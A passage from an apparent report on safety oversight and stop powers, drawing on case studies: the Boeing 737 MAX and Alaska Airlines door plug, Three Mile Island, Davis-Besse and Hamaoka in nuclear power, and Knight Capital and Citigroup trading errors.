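In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part of the work. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, this works because commercial flying takes place in stable, well-understood conditions. The arrangement depends on each party receiving accurate information from the others.

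In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also delegates much of the certification work to selected Boeing employees, whom Boeing continues to pay. The practical case for this is strong because the company's engineers know the design better than anyone else, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to replace them. But managers who want the aircraft delivered on time may also control the careers of the people checking it.

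The 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. *Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max, Blind to a Late Design Change* (The New York Times, 2019) reported that the first version was for rare high-speed manoeuvres and needed two kinds of sensor to agree. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, gave it more power over the tail and let it act on a single sensor. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

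Several groups of assessors lacked important information about this:

- An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the certification documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA's awareness of it was inadequate.
- Two of Boeing's technical pilots knew of the extension to low speeds but did not tell the FAA group that was deciding what training airline pilots needed. The group's 2017 report left MCAS out. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department. (A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.)
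- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the test result and did not report it to the FAA.

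Ladkin had asked why confirmation bias doesn't badly affect engineers who make findings for the FAA. The 737 MAX shows that these engineers can fail badly, though bias was only part of the cause. Even an unbiased assessor at the FAA would have judged MCAS without the results of that simulator test.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS. All 189 people on board died. Within ten days the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to deal with the symptoms. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on new software.

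An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the type on 11 March and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA still maintained on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities with the Lion Air 737 MAX crash of October 2018.

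In terms of the earlier inequality, the decision took much longer than detection. The FAA knew about the hazard within days of the first crash, but the second crash came on day 132 and the American grounding on day 135. Officials had expected pilots who knew the procedure to cope until the software was ready, an expectation based on the same assumptions about pilots that had supported the original approval.

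The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. The FAA had already taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX.

### The missing bolts on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

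On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The crew returned to Portland and everyone survived, with a few minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could repair damaged rivets. Boeing's procedure required a record whenever anyone removed a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection after the part was put back, but nobody recorded the work on the plug. Workers closed it without the bolts, and the aircraft made about 150 flights as the plug gradually moved upwards.

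This failure is especially hard to detect from records alone. An auditor who sampled Boeing's removal records could have found every one in order, because the missing record was not there to sample. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to start with an aircraft, notice evidence of work on it and then look for the matching record.

The FAA's product audits come closer to this, because inspectors check the parts and the work as well as the paperwork. After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks examining Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The New York Times (2024), in *F.A.A. Audit of Boeing's 737 Max Production Found Dozens of Issues*, reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13. At Spirit, inspectors saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and use liquid soap as a lubricant when fitting a seal.

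In its 2025 final report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA, whose surveillance and audit planning had not dealt with repeated problems in the same process. These problems were known, yet they persisted while the FAA was auditing the factory.

Delegation also remained a problem. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had made the right finding, which is some evidence that delegation can work, but the pressure came from inside the company that employed the colleague.

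The grounding came much faster than in 2019. Alaska Airlines grounded its 65 aircraft of the type on the night of the accident, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft across all operators the next day. The decision was easier because the damaged aircraft had a visible hole in its side, and airlines could inspect the rest of the fleet without waiting for new software. On 24 January the FAA approved an inspection procedure for returning the aircraft to service and capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month.

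The FAA has relaxed both of its main restrictions on Boeing. From late September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft again, with the two alternating weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

### Who can stop a flight or a fleet

In aviation, several people have the power to stop a flight, partly because they see different things. Under American rules, the captain has final authority over the aircraft and can turn back, land elsewhere or refuse to take off. In an emergency, the captain may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires.

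American airlines must also employ dispatchers, licensed specialists who plan flights and follow them from the ground. Under section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. If the captain thinks a line of storms is passable and the dispatcher doesn't, the flight doesn't leave until both are satisfied. Both work for the airline, so their independence depends on the law and on their licences, which an airline cannot take away.

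The captain and dispatcher can use these powers only on problems they know about. Before the first 737 MAX crash, most of the plane's crews had never heard of MCAS, so they had no reason to refuse an aircraft because of it.

Regulators can act on an entire aircraft type. An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition that exists in an aircraft and is likely to exist in others of the same design. It may require an inspection within a set number of flights, or forbid flight until the required work is done. The FAA used an emergency directive to ground the 737-9 in 2024. In 2019 it used a different kind of emergency order to prohibit all 737 MAX flights. Airlines lost money in both cases and could not refuse.

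Someone can also recommend stopping operations without having the power to order it. After the inquest into the Nimrod deaths, the coroner called for the fleet to be grounded until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave rejected this. He argued that the coroner had misunderstood the British requirement to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which considers the cost and difficulty of reducing it further. He added that he would have issued an interim report if he had seen an immediate threat to the fleet's airworthiness.

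Once an aircraft is in the air, stopping safely also takes time, because it has to land and may be hours from a runway. The Alaska crew reached one. The Nimrod crew had the authority to divert, but they had only six minutes, which was not enough time to reach Kandahar.

### What flight-data monitoring adds

Airliners record hundreds of measurements during each flight, including speed, height and the position of the controls. In flight-data monitoring, airline analysts check these recordings after ordinary flights for events outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast. International standards require these programmes for larger airliners, but American airlines run them voluntarily, with the FAA's encouragement.

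The main advantage is that analysts can examine nearly every flight, including those on which nothing went wrong. If pilots often arrive too high at one airport, the airline can change its training or ask for a different approach route before an accident happens. The recordings also show small deviations that a captain might never report, such as a slightly fast landing.

Flight data is usually analyzed after landing, sometimes days later. This meets the definition of continuous monitoring for a problem that builds up over months, but it is too slow for a fault that can destroy the aircraft on its next flight.

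On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same sensor fault on the same aircraft, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and reached Jakarta safely. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that their entry in the maintenance log left out the continuous stall warning and the fact that they had switched off the motor. The flight recorder had captured the event, but nobody analysed its data before the aircraft took off again the next morning. A complete log entry would probably have been more useful than the recorder, because engineers read the log before the next flight.

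Flight-data monitoring also covers only what the sensors measure and the analysts think to look for. No sensor on the Alaska aircraft detected whether the door plug had its bolts. Flight data also could not have corrected the Nimrod safety case's claim about fire protection, because the only way to check that claim was by inspecting the aircraft.

These are all failures, so they cannot show how often safety cases and delegated engineers succeed. The FAA's audits of Boeing come closer to giving a success rate, since Boeing passed 56 of the 89. But inspectors carried them out at a factory already under suspicion, so we can infer little from that rate about aviation as a whole. Statistical studies are needed to find out whether airlines that undergo safety audits have fewer accidents.

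## Accident investigations in nuclear power

### The Kemeny Commission on Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received an electrical signal to close, but the operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. Believing that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

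President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission found that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe. The rules were so long and complex that complying with them took immense effort, and the commissioners thought this effort could make plants less safe. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* warns that merely meeting government requirements "does not guarantee safety".

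According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commission concluded that the operators' training, for example, met the NRC's regulations but that those regulations were "shallow".

The industry had also had a warning in 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back the emergency cooling too. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send customers clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

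The Kemeny Commission wanted nuclear plants to meet strict government standards, and it also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

### How a reactor's operating limits work

An American reactor's licence includes *technical specifications*, which are operating limits that the NRC approves and the owner must obey. Engineers derive them from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from an NRC guide, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the limit is also 1,325.

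A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, sets out several kinds of limit, which apply as conditions get worse:

- A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run normally. If the plant falls below it, the owner must shut down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow, according to the current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.
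- A *limiting safety system setting* is the reading at which an automatic device must act, chosen so that it acts before the plant reaches a safety limit.
- A *safety limit* protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires a shutdown if the plant exceeds one. The owner then needs the NRC's formal authorisation to restart, as the nuclear engineer Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, explains.

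Most of the daily work concerns limiting conditions, which usually come with a deadline. Plants have duplicate safety equipment so that one failure cannot disable a whole system, and the limiting conditions generally require every duplicate to work. If one of two emergency pumps breaks, for example, the specifications might give the owner 72 hours to repair it before the plant has to shut down. One plant's specifications, in the NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, require an immediate move to hot shutdown when nothing else applies, and then cold shutdown within 36 hours.

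These deadlines exist partly because shutting down has risks of its own. An NRC analysis compared shutting down a reactor that has faulty emergency cooling with letting it run. The result depended heavily on how often the shutdown itself would interrupt the water supply to the reactor. It can therefore be safer to spend a few hours repairing a pump first.

In the earlier inequality, a timed action limits the time people have to decide and shut down. It doesn't limit detection time, because the clock normally starts when someone discovers the problem. The technical specifications deal with detection separately by requiring staff to test equipment at set intervals.

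Some faults develop too fast for a 72-hour deadline, so sensors trigger an automatic *trip*, also called a scram, when readings such as pressure or reactor power cross a set value. Plants have several sensors for each important reading and usually require at least two to agree, so that one broken sensor neither causes a trip nor prevents one. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, and procedures require them to act without waiting for a manager's approval if they think the reactor is unsafe.

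A tripped reactor is not yet in a safe state, because its fuel still gives off heat, at first around 6% of the full-power level, and staff must keep it cool for days. The trip worked at Three Mile Island and also at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems. Nuclear engineers know what a safe state requires, but a safe state is harder to define for an AI system.

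The NRC also keeps *resident inspectors* at every operating plant. They work there full time, walk around the equipment and read the owner's internal reports. The NRC can order the owner of an unsafe plant to shut it down. By 2004 it had done this to an operating plant only once, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. It ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987, after discovering control-room staff asleep there.

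### Why the NRC counts unplanned trips

The NRC counts each plant's unplanned reactor shutdowns, or trips, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year. A plant with more than three loses its "green" rating on that measure, the best of four. A trip usually means something else has already gone wrong, and the plant then has to rely on its safety equipment. Frequent trips may be a sign of poor maintenance. The count is also hard to fake, because a reactor that trips stops supplying the grid.

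Counting reactor trips gives owners a good reason to maintain their equipment, but it may also make an operator hesitate to trip the reactor manually. The NRC counts manual trips as well as automatic ones, so an operator who is sure that an automatic trip is coming gains nothing by waiting. An operator who thinks a trip can still be avoided does gain by waiting, since avoiding it keeps the plant's count down. It is hard to know how often this happens, because when an operator hesitates and then avoids a trip, there is no trip to count.

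### The warning signs at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, later had what GAO calls the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Its reactor had a carbon steel lid six inches thick, called the vessel head. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles passed through the head and housed the control rods' drive mechanisms. The cooling water inside the reactor contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel. In the 1990s some nozzles cracked, and water began to leak onto the head.

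The owner, FirstEnergy, and the NRC's inspectors saw several signs of this.

| Sign | What staff saw | How people treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of coolant | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a 1999 repair, up from 0.06 or less | As acceptable, because the limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001, after years when the coolers seldom needed any | As routine maintenance |
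| Acid and rust in the filters of radiation monitors | Monitors clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 | As a "distraction to plant personnel", in NRC inspection reports |
| Rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | Photographs from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 | As something FirstEnergy would clean up before restarting |

FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle responsible for most of the damage had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The NRC had set that limit in 1973, based on what instruments could then measure. A stricter rule already prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel and required a shutdown within about a day and a half of finding one. But no instrument could detect such a small leak while the plant was running, so operators couldn't use leak measurements to tell when the plant had broken this rule. Estimates of the total leakage varied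 so much from day to day that some were negative.

FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports falsely indicated that staff had cleaned the head in 2000. Staff had left some of the acid there because the restart schedule did not allow enough time to remove it. They could see the head only through small openings they called "mouse-holes". FirstEnergy had put off building better access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

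The resident inspectors were unlikely to work this out from the paperwork. FirstEnergy's staff wrote several hundred reports a month about problems at the plant, and one inspector told GAO that he would not have known what the rust meant. The specialists who might have known did not hear about the rust. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it paid less attention to the plant, which kept its green ratings until March 2002.

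People disagreed about whether FirstEnergy's staff had been careless or dishonest. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy said its staff had failed to apply what the industry knew about boric acid and had expected older plants to crack first. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, describes what happened as "deliberate neglect". The engineer David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream (2002) that in 1998 the acid had been so thick that staff couldn't see the metal beneath it. In a 2006 settlement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million. An honest misreading of the signs can therefore explain at most part of what happened.

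### The shutdown order that the NRC drafted

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

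By mid-November only Davis-Besse had not agreed to a date that satisfied the NRC. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. It argued that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 gave reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, and it sent photographs of the head. The NRC's staff thought the photographs were too poor to support this claim. They also pointed out that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles.

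The staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. The head of the NRC's reactor office wrote that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond that date without an inspection, and the agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November the NRC's executive director, Travers, sent the draft to the five commissioners who lead the agency. In the accompanying memo, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers wrote that the staff intended to issue the order after at least five working days.

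The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, described what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, told him about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The company offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, and to run the reactor slightly cooler until then. It also promised to assign an operator solely to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

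The next day, between 12 and 16 members of the NRC's staff met to consider the offer. They voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then called a second vote, on whether a nozzle failure or another serious event was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

The two votes put the burden of proof in different places. Under the draft order, FirstEnergy had to show that the plant was safe, and the company had not done so. The second vote was on whether the staff expected an accident. Someone who did not know whether the plant was safe could honestly vote for the order and then say that an accident in the next few weeks was unlikely.

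Bell also found that many staff wanted absolute proof of a violation before they would act, although the law allowed them to act if they merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. As GAO observed, the NRC could not get that proof without shutting the plant down for an inspection. The head of the reactor office told Bell that he had never had a legal basis for the order, but nobody else Bell's office interviewed had raised this concern. Some staff worried about a court case. But FirstEnergy's nuclear president had already told the NRC that if its experts remained unconvinced, a telephone call would be enough for him to shut the plant down without an order.

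The deadline was another weakness. The staff had chosen 31 December because it gave owners time to book scarce inspection equipment. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be more dangerous on 5 January, the staff had no good answer. Any deadline for a slowly growing risk is somewhat arbitrary, so this objection could defeat almost any such deadline.

The NRC also relied on a risk estimate. It put the chance of a cracked nozzle causing a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance of that loss damaging the core at 1 in 370. Together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year, or roughly 1 in 140,000 for the seven extra weeks. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was flawed and too low, but it still exceeded the yearly risk that the NRC generally accepted. It also covered only cracked nozzles, which turned out not to be the main danger.

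### What the delay risked, and who was to blame

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. In March, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor vessel head and found a pineapple-sized hole where the acid had eaten through all six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, kept the cooling water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

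In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another two to 13 months, but warned that the estimate was very uncertain. FirstEnergy's original shutdown date was six weeks after the actual one. At the low end of the estimate, the head would have failed just over two weeks after that original date. Repairs and preparations for restarting cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

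Bell concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners rejected this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the NRC's chairman replied for them that four of Bell's five findings were unjustified or misleading. He pointed out that the staff had correctly predicted the nozzle cracks but had not known about the corrosion, and he called criticising them for it "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He accepted that they should have recorded their reasons sooner. The NRC had taken a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation, and it had no list of who attended the meeting with the two votes.

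Meserve is right that the staff could not have weighed a danger they did not know about. But inspections are valuable partly because they reveal dangers nobody has predicted, and the staff had good reason to think they knew too little about this reactor. GAO found no evidence in the NRC's files to support or refute Bell's conclusion about the money. The NRC's records were too poor to show whether its decision had been reasonable.

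The NRC had a strong signal, the power to stop the plant and an owner who said he would comply, but it chose not to use that power. The threat of an order still brought the shutdown forward by six weeks. Owners often give way before an order is issued, which may explain why the NRC had issued so few. But a regulator that prefers to negotiate would also issue few orders, so the number of orders alone is not enough to tell whether the power works.

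GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC declined, saying its existing guidance was enough. It also rejected a recommendation to look for early signs of declining safety in how a company runs its plants, because it thought this would amount to managing the plants.

### The reform of NRC inspections in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Among other things, the agency must revise its system for overseeing reactors to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The 2024 ADVANCE Act had already called for more efficient NRC inspections. The NRC has given work under the order high priority. A notice on its *Operability Guidance* page listed this work, along with critical health and safety functions, among the activities that would continue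 during a lapse in government funding.

The order leaves the NRC to decide which inspections to shorten or drop. Its aim implies that inspectors would spend less time on matters the NRC considers minor and rely more on estimates of risk.

The case for this is reasonable. An inspector with several hundred reports to read each month will miss things, and might do better with fewer topics. The NRC told GAO that safety at nuclear plants had improved over more than 25 years of operating experience. Kemeny's commissioners had also thought that too many rules could distract people from safety.

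Much of the evidence against this approach comes from the Davis-Besse plant. In 2000 the NRC introduced a similar "risk-informed" system, which allowed its inspectors to report only problems of more than minor significance. They stopped reporting the plant's coolant leakage because it was below the limit. The NRC also discontinued its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid corrosion, because its staff had rarely had time to use it. In 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

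However, the 2000 reform did not cause the corrosion, and inspectors under the older system had missed it for years. In 1999 they found that FirstEnergy's programme for controlling boric acid was inadequate. They approved the company's plans to improve it but never checked whether the company had carried out all of them. More inspection hours would have helped only if inspectors had used them to examine the reactor head.

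A lighter system would be easier to defend if the NRC kept some unscheduled, detailed inspections at its highest-rated plants. Otherwise a good rating leads to fewer inspections, which makes the NRC less likely to discover that the rating is wrong.

### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Inspecting a plant can reveal rust, but not how an engineer at head office chose the numbers in a calculation. Chubu Electric, a Japanese power company, owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its reactors have been off since 2011, when the government asked Chubu to shut them down after the Fukushima disaster. To restart two of them, Chubu had to show Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority how strong an earthquake they might face.

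Chubu told the regulator that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves and chosen the one closest to the average as its "representative wave". An outside committee of lawyers reported in September 2026 that staff had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected the other 19 so that it would appear closest to the average (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). The committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion.

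The trick is hard to detect from the documents. Suppose a manager wants to claim that the typical employee has a 30-minute journey to work, when the true figure is 45. She finds one colleague who takes 30 minutes, then adds 19 more whose journeys average 30. An auditor who recalculates the average will find it correct. To discover the deception, the auditor has to see the journey times of the employees the manager left out, or draw a new sample. At Hamaoka this would have meant examining the simulations that Chubu discarded, or generating new ones without its help.

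The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reported that the regulator broadly approved Chubu's earthquake figure in September 2023. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told the newspaper that the work was so specialised that the company may have had too little internal oversight of it.

An outside source exposed the fraud by contacting the regulator through Japan's whistleblower system in February 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026), and Chubu admitted the misconduct that December. Chubu's own report, described in Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*, traces the manipulation back to 2012 at the latest and acknowledges that the company received several internal warnings from 2018 onwards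 and did nothing. Chubu also could not identify everyone involved, partly because it had never written down its criteria for choosing a representative wave.

The outside committee found that workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, as World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported. Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its applications to restart the reactors. It submitted an improvement plan in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

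Chubu deceived its regulator for longer than FirstEnergy appears to have done, but its deception put the public in less danger. Davis-Besse was already running, and the NRC's staff felt they needed proof of danger to stop it. Hamaoka was shut down, and Chubu needed approval to restart it. The regulator accepted a false figure in 2023, but it still had other parts of the application to review, and the reactors were still off when the whistleblower came forward.

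## Failures and enforcement cases in finance

The NRC had months to decide what to do about Davis-Besse. An automated trading firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff work out what is going wrong, so it needs controls that act while it trades. A bank's finances usually weaken over months or years, which gives its supervisors time to act, though they don't always use it.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

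Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the American securities regulator, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

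Knight sent orders to exchanges through an automated router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. A function in the router called Power Peg used a running count of the shares traded to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

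In late July 2012, Knight installed new router code that reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working count to stop it. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

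Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff, starting at about 8:01. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Anyone who had understood the first one would have had 89 minutes to fix the fault before it cost Knight any money.

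Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

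Knight's loss of $460 million, spread evenly over 45 minutes, comes to about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after one minute would have saved about $450 million, and a halt after ten minutes about $358 million. The real loss built up less evenly because Knight's mistaken repair made the problem worse partway through, and the final figure depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions. But the calculation gives a reasonable idea of what an automatic stop would have been worth. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they went past their profit-and-loss limits.

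### What Knight's reviews had checked

Knight was subject to a rule designed for this kind of accident. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the agency adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires three things that bear on the difference between records and live control:

- Brokers must keep a written description of their risk controls.
- The controls must be reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit.
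- Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so nobody noticed that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

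Knight's written procedures for later reviews were incomplete. Staff disagreed about whether some of them required evaluating the controls or only confirming that the controls existed. The router's team had no written procedure for installing code, although other groups at Knight did. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. More documentation would have helped in this case, provided that staff followed it.

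The chief executive's certificate was also defective. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements and believed the same. The chief executive would therefore have signed a correctly worded certificate too, so the error made no difference on 1 August.

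Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them. Still, the case shows that a firm can certify its controls in good faith while lacking the one it needs.

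### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the order's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains why the trader didn't notice the mistake. One field on the screen normally showed the order's total value, but the price feed was down and the system had used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

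At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible. The full list filled 40 screens, but the trader could continue without scrolling through it. Some warnings were *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. One soft block should have shown the total value of the order, but price data was missing, so it showed only a message that the total could not be found. A final box showed the total for the shares that had passed the hard blocks, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

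The table follows the order through Citigroup's systems. The values are rounded.

| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's original entry | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
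| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value. However, they checked the order for each stock separately and let through any that was below both $2 billion and 200 million shares. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. By the time of the error its limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the whole order. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the error.

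Citigroup also benefited because its trading algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, although this feature wasn't meant to catch errors. In nearly 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. This slow pace lengthened the time to serious harm in the earlier inequality. Even so, a major European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close while the algorithm was trading, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

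### Fast alerts and slow responses

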